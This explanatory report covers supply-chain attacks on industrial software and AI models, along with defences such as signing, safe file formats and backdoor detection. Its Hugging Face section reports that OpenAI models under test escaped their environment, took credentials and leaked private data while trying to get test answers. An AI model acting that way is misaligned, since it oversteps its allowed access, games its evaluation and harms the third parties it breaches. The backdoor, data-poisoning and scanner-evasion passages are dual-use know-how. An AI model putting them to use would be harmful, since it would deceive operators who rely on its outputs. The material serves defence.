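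Some plants that had not bought Orion were still exposed. Dragos knew of at least two global equipment makers that used compromised versions on their maintenance and remote connections into customers' industrial networks. Contractors' connections are easy to leave out of an inventory, and Dragos also warned that plant staff sometimes buy software outside the approved list. In some installations, Orion collects data directly from PLCs or field equipment, and an attacker could have used it to change those devices' settings if access rules were loose.

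The utilities reported no significant follow-on activity. NERC offered reassurance because the "overwhelming majority" saw no sign of the malware communicating with its operators. That is good evidence where a network records its traffic, but many OT networks don't. Dragos found that none of the industrial customers it assessed in 2019 had centralised logging and network visibility before it arrived. It told companies with an affected version and less than nine months of logs to assume that attackers had got in. Security specialists quoted by Utility Dive were similarly cautious, and one warned that the attackers could have left something behind in control devices.

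The security company FireEye discovered the compromise in December 2020, when it investigated a theft of its own hacking tools and traced the intrusion to Orion. By then the first infected updates had been in circulation for about nine months, and none of the utilities had reported the compromise.

### Viasat: commands instead of an update

On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat reported in March that the attackers had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

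The attackers used the power to manage Viasat's modems rather than a forged update. Viasat found no evidence that anyone had altered its modem software or firmware images. The security company SentinelOne identified a program for wiping modems that it believed the attackers had used, and Viasat said this was consistent with its findings. Whether or not they used that program, checking the signature on Viasat's official firmware would have revealed nothing wrong.

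The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. One of them was the German wind turbine maker Enercon, which lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating power under their own automatic controls. The loss mainly affected maintenance, since a fault that staff would normally see on a screen could now require a visit. Modems began dropping off the network within hours, so the effect was soon obvious, but the cause took longer to establish.

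The Viasat attack may be the closest match to an attack on a hosted model, because a vendor can also change a hosted model for thousands of plants at once without sending them a file. The turbines were safe because they could run without the connection. A pumping station that stops when it loses the model's forecasts would not have that protection.

### X_Trader and 3CX: one supplier leads to another

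In 2022 an employee of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, installed X_Trader, a program for trading futures, on a personal computer. Its maker, Trading Technologies, had retired the program in 2020 but left it available for download, and North Korean hackers had put malware in the installer. They stole the employee's 3CX login, entered 3CX's network and reached the systems that built its desktop app. The security company Mandiant, which investigated for 3CX, said in April 2023 that it had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

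Both programs carried valid signatures from their makers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls*, a catalogue entry on how attackers abuse signing, lists other validly signed malware. 3CX said at the time that more than 600,000 companies used its products, but nobody has published a reliable count of those that installed the infected versions. The attackers seem to have been selective about which victims to pursue.

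Symantec reported in April 2023 that the infected X_Trader installer had also reached two energy companies, one in the United States and one in Europe. It did not report any interference with their equipment. Companies that generate power also trade it, so compromised futures-trading software such as X_Trader is a risk to them, though not an obvious one.

Customers' security software began flagging the 3CX app about a week before CrowdStrike and other companies identified the attack in late March 2023. On 3CX's forum, some customers asked whether the warnings were false alarms. The question was reasonable because the program was signed and came from a known vendor, but it delayed the response by several days. Control-room staff would probably react the same way if the result of a simple check didn't match the output of a new version of a model they had trusted for years.

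### AI suppliers, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 attackers tampered with the release process of Ultralytics, a popular toolkit for image-recognition models of the kind that factories use for quality control. The new version installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. According to an analysis by the Python Package Index, the public service that distributes the toolkit, the attackers added the program after developers had reviewed the code. The release came with genuine records of where it was built, which helped investigators but did not protect users. Users noticed the attack within hours because their processor use jumped. The malware was ordinary code, and a subtle change to a model would not have caused such a jump.

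In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product for company websites, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. The breach did not involve a malicious update. The attackers exploited the standing permission that customers had given the vendor to read their records, and a vendor that retrains models on plant data often has similar permission.

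Attackers can also impersonate a supplier without breaching it. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* reports that in May 2026 a fake OpenAI project containing malware became one of the trending projects on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own systems were not involved, and popularity on the site was evidently a poor guide to who had uploaded the files.

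### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two months later, OpenAI's models carried out a real intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack the site, but they got out of their test environment and into part of Hugging Face's production systems. They were trying to obtain the solutions to the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

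Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for the company's services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials to the company's messaging platform.

People who download models mainly need to know whether the intruder altered any. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and its check of the software it publishes found no problems. Customers therefore apparently received nothing false, and there was no forged release whose signature they could have checked. But OpenAI reports that the models had working credentials that could write to some users' accounts, and that they copied some private test data into a public dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging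 Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) rightly notes that finding that nobody shipped an unauthorised package doesn't prove that nobody could have. These models were looking for test answers, but an intruder with similar access who was targeting power stations might have looked for a popular forecasting model to alter.

The notice doesn't mention any effect on industrial equipment. The danger to a plant would come through its vendor, which might download a public model, adapt it and send the result to every customer.

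Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion within days, far sooner than in most earlier cases. OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own computers. An operator that plans to use a hosted assistant in an emergency should find out beforehand whether safeguards will block its requests.

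### Has a tampered model reached a plant?

No attacker in the cases above altered a model that a plant was using. MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), a reference entry on supplier attacks against control systems, doesn't include such a case either. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, revised the entry in October 2026. The entry's three examples are the Havex malware, the group behind Havex, and TEMP.Veles, a group that targeted several industrial vendors and is best known for attacking the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

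This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the entry gives examples and doesn't try to count attacks. Companies also have little reason to publicise an attack, and many could not tell one from drift or a faulty meter. The risk of a compromised supplier is well established, but the risk of a tampered model is best described as plausible and undemonstrated.

### What would have stopped each attack

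No single control would have worked in every case. Signing would probably have helped against Havex, but it did not stop the SolarWinds or 3CX attacks. The table lists the control that seems most useful for each case, based on how the attack worked and what investigators recommended.

| Case | Control that would have stopped or limited it | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Havex | Vendors sign installers with a key kept off the website, and plants refuse unsigned files | An attacker who reaches the signing key or the build system |
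| NotPetya | A separate network for software that only one office needs, as Talos advised afterwards | Damage to the computers on that network |
| SolarWinds | Letting the monitoring server contact only addresses it needs; keeping OT network logs | Malware that communicates through the vendor's own server, as NotPetya's backdoor did |
| Viasat | A second person's approval and a speed limit for commands to many devices; equipment that runs safely when disconnected | An intruder who controls both approvers' accounts |
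| X_Trader and 3CX | Keeping build systems out of reach of ordinary staff logins; removing retired software from download sites | A compromised tool inside the build system itself |
| Ultralytics | Installing a fixed, tested version and waiting several days before moving to a new one | Tampering that nobody notices in those days |
| Drift | Tokens that expire quickly and can read only the records the product needs | Theft of those records while a token is valid |
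| Hugging Face | Isolating systems that run uploaded code; short-lived credentials with few rights | Changes made with rights that a service really needs |

The controls for Hugging Face come from SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which argues that the attacker was new but used mostly familiar techniques. A vendor that adapts public models can add its own check by recording a model's hash when it first tests the model and refusing any later copy whose hash doesn't match.

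The operator could have applied only some of these controls: separating networks, keeping logs, delaying updates and making sure that equipment could run without the vendor. It couldn't have protected the vendor's build system or stopped the vendor's staff from installing infected software at home. The operator's controls mostly limit the damage, and they work whether the bad update contains code or weights.

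### Where the comparison with models fails

Attacks on model updates closely resemble past compromises of industrial suppliers in everything that happens before a model runs. An attacker can steal a release manager's password, replace a file on a website or tamper with a product before the vendor signs it, whatever the file contains. A single breach also spreads to many customers in much the same way.

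Investigators were able to find the backdoor in M.E.Doc by examining the infected file. ESET compared the parts of an infected version with those of a clean one and found an extra part in the infected version. Talos showed exactly where the attackers had inserted their code. From this the two teams worked out what information the backdoor stole, how it communicated and which six commands it accepted. Victims then knew which passwords to change and what traces to look for on their computers.

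Weights can't be read that way. When a vendor retrains a demand model with two million weights, the new data will normally shift most of them a little, so a comparison with last month's version shows nearly two million differences. If an attacker has made the model underestimate water demand on very hot days, the cause may be spread across thousands of these weights, and nothing in the comparison shows that they relate to heat. Engineers can test the model's forecasts for hot days, but only if they think to do so.

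A few industrial models, such as a short list of rules or a formula with five coefficients, are exceptions because an engineer can read them. A hash also works as well for weights as for code in checking whether two files are identical.

Code inspection has limits too. M.E.Doc's full installation was about 1.5 gigabytes, and ESET said it couldn't rule out other backdoors. Thousands of SolarWinds customers had the infected file for months, and any of them could have taken it apart. In practice, people inspected the code after something else had made them suspicious. Being able to read code therefore helps more with investigating a compromise than with preventing one, so an operator would be much worse off investigating a tampered model than tampered code.

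Investigators need old versions of a product to trace a compromise. ESET could examine every M.E.Doc update from 2017 because copies still existed. The customer of a hosted model never has a copy, and a version that gave bad advice may be gone within months unless the vendor keeps it. The operator can still save the model's inputs and outputs and use them to find when its behaviour changed.

A tampered model may also show none of the signs that defenders usually look for. NERC was reassured by the lack of communication between the malware and its operators, but altered weights can work without any, because the attacker has already built in the behaviour. They don't install a program or make a processor run hot, as the Ultralytics malware did, and they contain nothing for an antivirus scan to recognise.

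In one respect, though, weights are safer than code. The M.E.Doc backdoor could run any command on a customer's computer, copy its files and install more malware, whereas a file that contains just weights can only change the model's outputs. The harm therefore depends on what the plant does with those outputs. A company that limits how much a forecast can change its pump settings also limits what an attacker can achieve by tampering with the forecast.

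## What can an attacker hide in a model update?

Many model files contain more than weights, so an attacker can hide malicious code in an update as well as a backdoor in the weights. The code runs on the computer that loads the file and can do anything the logged-in user can do. The backdoor changes only the model's answers, and only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger.

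Researchers have repeatedly found malicious code in public model files, and an operator can block most of it by requiring a safe file format. Backdoors in a model's weights have so far appeared mostly in research, but they are harder to defend against because no file format keeps them out and no known test reliably finds them.

### Model files that run code

Engineers build most models in Python, whose standard tool for saving objects to disk is a module named pickle. Pickle writes a small program that rebuilds the object, and Python runs that program whenever somebody loads the file. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, explained in January 2026 that PyTorch's file format wraps pickle files in a container and that some other toolkits use pickle directly. An attacker can add instructions to that program that copy passwords or open a remote connection. The model can still load and forecast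 normally, so the engineer who installed it sees nothing odd.

Developers have known for years that pickle is unsafe, but they put up with the risk because the format is convenient. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that pickle still dominates in practice, although safer formats exist.

The harm depends on which machine loads the file. For an on-site model, that machine could be a server that holds the password to the historian, or a laptop that an engineer also uses to program PLCs. For a hosted model, the vendor's machines load the file, so the code could reach the data of every customer those machines serve.

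*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites two earlier searches of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (roughly one in 8,400), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). Both are minimum counts, because the searches may have missed some. Anyone can upload files to Hugging Face, so malicious models are probably much rarer among a vendor's own releases, unless the vendor has adapted a public model.

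### Files that hold only numbers

Hugging Face's safetensors format stores arrays of numbers and a short block of text that describes them. It has no place for instructions, so reading the file shouldn't run anything. By default, PyTorch now loads only weights and limits which functions a pickle file can call.

Besides the weights, the software that runs a model needs details such as the number of layers, which often come in a separate configuration file. Salesforce's forecasting library Uni2TS accepted only safetensors files for the weights. But Palo Alto Networks found that the library would also run any function named in the configuration file, so an attacker who edited that file could run any code. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025, and as of that December, Palo Alto Networks knew of no real attacks that had used it. Palo Alto Networks also found similar flaws in a library from NVIDIA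 and in one that Apple had developed with a Swiss university.

Uni2TS is a useful warning because it loads the kind of forecasting model a utility might use. An operator with a "safetensors only" rule would have accepted a malicious update. The rule has to cover every file in the package and the version of the software that reads them.

### What scanners missed in 2025 and 2026

Most scanners for model files read the pickle program without running it and check the functions it calls against a list of forbidden or permitted functions. A list of forbidden functions is always incomplete, because thousands of harmless-looking functions in Python's libraries can call a dangerous one indirectly, while a list of permitted functions causes false alarms whenever a toolkit adds a feature. Some scanners use both lists and leave the unclear cases to the user, who usually knows less about pickle than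 the scanner's developers.

Researchers have repeatedly bypassed these scanners. Liu and colleagues identified 22 ways in which five common toolkits load pickle data, and 19 of them escaped all the scanners they tested. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of them. In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* disclosed three critical flaws that let malicious files get past PickleScan, one of the most widely used scanners. The strongest attack from Pradhan and colleagues, published in July 2026, had an evasion rate of 63% across ten scanners.

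Researchers have also found ways to bypass PyTorch's weights-only mode. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a memory flaw that does this, and Pradhan and colleagues used a different method. The mode still reads a file that contains instructions and is designed to block the dangerous ones. A format that contains no instructions is safer because it doesn't depend on this filtering.

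People designed these attacks to evade the scanners, and some of the scanners' makers have since fixed the flaws. A clean scan shows only that a file contains no attack the scanner recognises. Scanning takes little effort and is worth doing, but an operator gets more protection from refusing pickle files altogether and first loading each new model on a machine with no network connection and no valuable passwords. Even then, the loading software may have an undiscovered bug, and neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights.

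### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that contain the trigger and labels them with the output the attacker wants. Training then minimises this sum:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean examples + average of ℓ(f(x′), t) over triggered examples

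Here f is the model and ℓ is the loss on one example. For a forecasting model, x is an ordinary stretch of past readings and y is what happened next. The altered readings x′ contain the trigger, and t is the attacker's target. An honest vendor would minimise the first average, and the second ties the trigger to the target. A model with many weights can usually keep both averages low, since triggered readings are rare and the model can learn to treat them differently from ordinary ones.

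A backdoored model can pass ordinary accuracy tests because the test data normally contain no triggers, so its behaviour on triggered inputs doesn't affect its score. Even a few triggered examples would barely change the average error. If one test example in 1,000 contained the trigger and the model's error on it were ten times the normal error, the overall error would rise by only 0.9%. Legitimate retraining can easily change accuracy by more than that.

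An attacker who controls the training can use this sum directly. One who can only tamper with the data can overwrite parts of the recorded history with the trigger followed by the target, and the model then learns to predict the target after the trigger during the vendor's normal training. This second route matters for models that a vendor retrains on a plant's own sensor readings, because the attacker might not need to breach the vendor.

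### BadTime: a backdoor planted by an outside trainer

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a situation close to that of an operator whose vendor has turned malicious or lost control of its training system. A customer sends its data, choice of model and training settings to an outside company whose platform the attacker controls. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure but not the model's architecture, which the customer can inspect. After delivery, the attacker has no access to the model. To activate the backdoor they planted in training, they must write the trigger into a few of the live inputs, for example by tampering with smart meters, falsifying readings in transit or compromising an outside data feed.

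The tests covered seven datasets and six kinds of forecasting model. Four of the datasets record the loads and oil temperature of electricity transformers in China. The others cover the electricity use of 321 customers, weather measurements and exchange rates. In most tests the model read 96 past time steps and forecast the next 96, and the attacker tried to bend the forecast of one variable into a chosen shape, such as a hump. The trigger changed 28 readings, split between two variables, which is about 4% of the input for a transformer dataset with seven variables.

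Xiang and colleagues found that BadTime's triggered forecasts were on average 0.288 from the attacker's target, compared with 0.673 for BackTime, a 2024 attack designed for forecasts of up to 12 steps. An untampered model's forecasts were about 0.72 from the target, so BackTime barely worked on these longer forecasts. BadTime came closer than BackTime in all 42 combinations of dataset and model. On clean data, a BadTime-altered model's average forecasting error was only 0.7% higher than an untampered model's.

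A small disturbance in the input normally fades over a long forecast, so BadTime puts the trigger in the variables that most influence the one under attack, at the times when their influence is greatest. Because triggered examples are rare in the training data, the attacker also gives them extra weight.

The longest forecast ran 720 steps ahead, or 30 days of hourly readings, but Xiang and colleagues tested this length with only one transformer dataset and one model. The target shape covered the first 55% of the forecast, about 16 days. The gap was 0.505, compared with 0.960 for an untampered model and 0.336 for BadTime at 96 steps. The attacker can thus push a month-long forecast in the chosen direction, but less precisely than a four-day one. With the same dataset and model, the attack still worked when only 1% of the training examples, roughly 85 of 8,450, contained the trigger.

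The trigger is also hard to spot in the live data. It is smooth and stays close to each variable's historical range, so a simple range check would probably miss it. Two anomaly detectors, set to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs, each flagged on average no more than 8% of the triggered inputs in any dataset. They did much better at detecting a crude shift of the same readings.

Xiang and colleagues tried three ways a customer could clean the model after delivery. One was fine-tuning, which here means training the delivered model further on data the customer knows to be clean. The table shows how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed. A figure of 100% would mean the model was as far from the attacker's target as one that nobody had tampered with.

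| Share of training data used | Transformer data, hourly | Transformer data, every 15 minutes | Weather data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 18% | 20% |
| 10% | 65% | 29% | 34% |
| 20% | 81% | 57% | 66% |
| 50% | 89% | 86% | 95% |

With half the training data, fine-tuning removed almost all of the backdoor on all three datasets, and no other repair did. Deleting the least active parts of the model removed 12% to 34% of it. Combining the two methods worked better than fine-tuning alone on the two transformer datasets, removing 96% and 98% with half the data, but it removed only 62% on the weather data. None of these repairs changed the model's ordinary accuracy much, so the customer couldn't use accuracy to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

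A customer that fine-tunes on half the data redoes much of the work it paid the vendor to do. It also needs a copy of the model that it can train, which rules out most hosted models and many that come built into a device. It would have to repeat the work after every update.

### Looking for the backdoor in the training data

Computer scientists have developed many defences against backdoors, mostly for models that classify images. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted thirteen of them to forecasting and found that none gave more than partial protection. The best ones needed data known to be clean, which is hard to guarantee for years of sensor readings. Detectors that check each input while the model is running did little better than guessing, and took at least four times as long as the forecast itself, sometimes about 100 times.

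Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why defences can miss poisoned data. First, an attacker usually poisons only some of the variables, so a defence that checks all the readings from a given time together is checking mostly clean data. Second, a forecasting model learns poisoned examples almost as quickly as clean ones, so a defence can't identify them by their loss.

Their own defence, TimeGuard, checks each variable separately and trains the model only on the parts of the data that look reliable. On a traffic dataset attacked with BackTime, it pushed the triggered forecasts nearly three times as far from the attacker's target while raising the ordinary error by less than 3%. But on transformer data, it barely beat the best older defence and raised the ordinary error by 14%.

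Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, proposed a defence called SafeTime. It ignores the trigger and looks for the false answers that teach the model to respond to it. Let Δ be the change the attacker makes to the right answer in a poisoned example. If training minimises the squared error, the best possible model forecasts the average outcome for each input. Their central proposition follows:

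triggered forecast − natural forecast = average of Δ over examples with that triggered input

Suppose an attacker wants a backdoor that makes a demand forecast 150 units too low whenever the trigger is present. The attacker can change the demand figures in the poisoned training examples by widely varying amounts, but the changes must average −150, because the model learns only the average. Each additional poisoned example strengthens the backdoor but gives the defender more evidence of it.

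SafeTime looks for movements that are unusual for the time of day and checks whether similar ones recur more often than chance and the daily routine would explain. It then replaces the training answers for each suspicious variable with estimates calculated from the other variables. Any forecasting model can then train on the repaired data. The procedure took 1 to 14 minutes on a single processor core.

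Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime on three traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one electricity dataset, with six model architectures and four attacks. They measured how often a forecast came closer to the attacker's target than to what happened, and subtracted the rate without the trigger. Before the defence, this "implanted effect" reached 0.998, where 1 would mean that forecasts always came closer to the target with the trigger and never without it. Afterwards it was at most 0.096, except for one combination that reached 0.124. SafeTime also beat TimeGuard, which made no real difference against one of the newer attacks.

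These are strong results, but all the forecasts were 12 steps long and BadTime was not among the attacks. SafeTime also has trouble when an attacker poisons very few variables. In one test, an attacker who knew exactly how SafeTime worked stopped poisoning 95 of 96 variables and kept only the one SafeTime had missed. That backdoor survived almost intact. This gap is serious for a plant because an attacker may need to poison only one variable to hide a failing bearing. SafeTime can also raise false alarms when it has few variables to compare. On the clean weather data, it wrongly flagged 8 of 21 variables, and repairing them raised the average forecasting error by 4.4%.

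An operator that buys a finished model can't apply SafeTime or TimeGuard on its own, because SafeTime inspects the data before training and TimeGuard works during training. The operator receives only the weights, or only forecasts if the vendor hosts the model. If the operator supplied the training data, it could run SafeTime on its own copy. This would help against someone who had tampered with its sensors, but an attacker like the one in BadTime adds the poison after the data have left the operator. SafeTime therefore mainly protects an honest vendor from bad data. To use it against a dishonest vendor, the operator would have to train the model itself.

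### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test, present or future, can detect some kinds of backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature, which lets a computer check who approved a file. The attacker adds a hidden signature check to the model and keeps the secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a tiny change to an input so that it encodes a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker chose. Without the key, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. The proof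 assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online commerce already relies on. A tester who can read the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

The second construction works even against a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that starts from a large set of random numbers and trains only its final layer. The attacker hides the backdoor by drawing the starting numbers from a slightly different distribution than usual, then trains the model honestly. To tell the two distributions apart, the tester would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem closely related to those behind some modern encryption.

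The proofs rule out a general test for backdoors if their assumptions hold. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the second proof doesn't cover the deep networks in the BadTime experiments. An operator may also be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which can mask a tiny trigger. But when Obioma and colleagues tried similar smoothing on forecasting models, it barely reduced the success of two attacks, perhaps because their triggers were larger.

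The first construction is more relevant to a plant because it defeats testing by customers of a hosted model. Such a customer could run a million test inputs and learn nothing about this type of backdoor.

### A few hundred documents in a language model

An attacker may be able to tamper with a maintenance assistant without breaching anyone's systems, because companies train language models on huge amounts of public text, and anybody can publish text. Until recently it seemed reasonable to assume that larger models were safer, because a fixed number of malicious pages would make up a smaller share of their training data.

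Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents with a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

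Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. A believable but wrong torque setting for one make of turbine would be far worse, but nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to plant one in a much larger commercial model. The team saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make models obey harmful requests. Fine-tuning may be the weaker point for industrial products, since a vendor that adapts a general model to its own manuals and service records works with far less text and may check little of it. A large training set is therefore not enough to show that a vendor's model is safe.

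### How well the evidence fits a plant

Most of the forecasting experiments used traffic, weather and electricity data. These resemble the inputs of a demand model like the water company's, and the transformer datasets come from real grid equipment. But all these datasets contain few of the abrupt changes found in plant data, such as when a pump starts, a valve sticks or a technician replaces a sensor. Such events might make a trigger harder to detect, or they might keep the model from responding to it.

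To use a backdoor, an attacker must also get the trigger into the model's live inputs, which is a real obstacle. A backdoor helps even an attacker who can already falsify readings, because a small, normal-looking change to a few of them can then distort a forecast for days. Misleading an untampered model would probably take larger changes, which staff or an alarm might notice. A weather feed from an outside company may be the easiest place to put the trigger, because it lies beyond the plant's own defences.

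An attacker could avoid needing access to live data by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a very hot day. But the operator's old records contain hot days too, so an engineer could find the problem by checking the model's accuracy on those days separately.

Much less is known about closed control loops. The forecasting experiments used recorded data, which didn't change in response to the forecasts. In a plant, a false forecast changes what the pumps do, which changes the next readings and might weaken the trigger or strengthen its effect. The nearest evidence comes from road traffic. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in simulated controllers for self-driving cars. Particular combinations of nearby cars' speeds and positions triggered the controller to cause a traffic jam or a crash. In normal driving, the controller's performance fell by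 at most 1%. Backdoors can therefore work in a control loop, at least in simulation, and another driver could trigger one without tampering with the car's sensors.

Experiments on industrial fault and attack detection are few, and their results are mixed. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison a detector that was regularly retrained on new readings from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. Without using a trigger, they added readings meant to gradually teach the detector that a particular attack was normal. The detector withstood the poisoning for all ten attacks they considered relevant. A year later, working with Biggio, they reported poisoning that succeeded on real industrial data. The first result offers operators little reassurance, because the attacker in these experiments could only add readings, while a compromised vendor can replace the whole detector.

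## Can an update cause harm without an attacker?

Yes, a vendor can train a new version carefully, test it honestly and still send a plant a worse model than the one it replaces. Software engineers call it a regression when a new version fails at something the old one did well. A plant can also lose a model because the vendor retires it, goes bankrupt or has to stop supplying it.

Operators seldom publicly report regressions in industrial models, so nobody knows how common they are. A simple calculation for the water company with 40 pumping stations still gives an idea of how much trouble a small regression could cause.

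### A small loss of accuracy and a lot of alarms

Suppose the company buys a second model, which looks for failing pumps. Every 15 minutes it gives each station a score, and a score above a threshold sets off an alarm in the control room. That makes 96 scores a day for each station and 3,840 for all 40, nearly all of them for healthy pumps.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on normal data | 0.1% | 0.3% |
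| Accuracy on normal data | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| False alarms a day | about 4 | about 12 |
| Real alarms, if one pump a week is failing | 1 in 28 | 1 in 82 |

A vendor could truthfully describe this as a loss of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, but the control room now gets a false alarm about every two hours instead of every six. After 81 false alarms, few people would hurry to check the next one. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract staff, add to their mental load and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. They advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones, as in the last row.

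A very small change can triple the number of false alarms. If the scores for healthy pumps follow a bell curve, the threshold only has to drop from 3.09 to 2.75 standard deviations above the average score. The vendor might have lowered the threshold on purpose to catch more faults, or retraining might have raised all the scores slightly while the threshold stayed the same. A shift the other way would cause fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

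### Other ways an honest update goes wrong

An update can improve a model's average performance but make it much worse at one site. Say the next release halves the false-alarm rate at 39 stations, to 0.05%, but raises it to 2% at the fortieth, which has an old type of pump that few of the vendor's other customers use. The company's total falls slightly, from 3.84 false alarms a day to 3.79, but the fortieth station goes from one false alarm every ten days to about two a day. The vendor would report an improvement, so the company needs a separate figure for each station.

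Changes in scaling are also hard to see. Engineers often prepare readings for a model by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the old demand model used an average flow of 600 cubic metres an hour and a standard deviation of 100, and the retrained one uses 500 and 80. If the company's program still applies the old figures, a reading of 700 becomes (700 − 600) / 100 = 1, which the new model treats as 500 + 80 = 580 cubic metres an hour. No error message appears, and a check of data types like the one in Beckhoff's TwinCAT would pass, because the input is still an ordinary number. Somebody would probably notice a mix-up between cubic metres an hour and litres a second on the first day, because it changes every reading by a factor of 3.6.

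A slower model can cause harm if the process needs its answers quickly. In a loop that corrects a chlorine dose every second, a two-second delay would leave the controller working from an old answer or none. The same delay makes no difference to a pump score that comes every 15 minutes. A provider can slow down a hosted model without changing its weights, for instance by moving it to busier machines.

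Retraining on data from a bad period can also cause harm. If a flow meter reads 10% low for 90 days and the vendor retrains on the last 180, half the history is wrong and the new forecasts will be roughly 5% too low. With 720 days of history the error would be nearer 1%, but the model would also adapt more slowly to real changes. The problem is worse for a fault detector, because if a bearing was wearing out during those months, the retrained model may treat its vibration as normal. Even after the meter or bearing is repaired, somebody has to remove the bad days and train the model again.

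### Telling a regression from drift

Drift occurs when the plant changes but the model does not, for example when a new housing estate raises demand or a fitter installs a different pump. Control-room staff may see the same symptoms as they would after a bad update.

The best way to check whether an update caused a problem is to run the old version on this week's data. If the old version does well, the update caused the problem, and returning to that version (a rollback) should fix it. If the old version also does badly, the plant or its sensors have probably changed, which is known as drift, and a rollback won't help. The date when the problem began is weaker evidence. Drift is usually gradual, but a new pump can cause it overnight, and a faulty model installed in winter may not fail until the first hot week of summer.

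Customers of a hosted model often can't run the old version for comparison, but they can resend the same few hundred saved inputs each week. If the answers change, drift in the inputs can't be the cause, because the inputs are the same. With a language model, customers need to send each question several times, because the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

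The best-documented failure of a non-malicious update involved security software. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack and frequently receives files of new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the faulty release at 04:09 UTC. The file contained configuration data, not code or an AI model. A program already on the customer's machine reads such data, much as a plant's software reads a file of weights.

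CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of pattern the company added in February 2024. It had 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 inputs. This did no harm for months because every file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never checked the missing input. One of the patterns released on July 19 required the program to compare the 21st input. The program read past the end of its input list, and because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

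Several checks had missed the mismatch:

- The developers' 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard in the 21st field.
- The tool that validates new files checked this one against the definition with 21 fields, so the file passed.
- A stress test in the real program had used an earlier test pattern, and CrowdStrike did not repeat it for each new one.
- Earlier files of the same type had worked on customers' machines.

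CrowdStrike then sent out the file without a staged release, in which a vendor updates a few customers before the rest. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Computers running Linux or macOS don't use the file, so they kept working. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by July 29. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which would be slow for a company with computers at 40 pumping stations.

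CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't name any customers, and there seems to be no public list of the plants that stopped. Business Insider reported at the time that Tesla had halted some production lines in Texas and Nevada. As in the NotPetya attack, a failure of ordinary Windows computers was enough to stop production.

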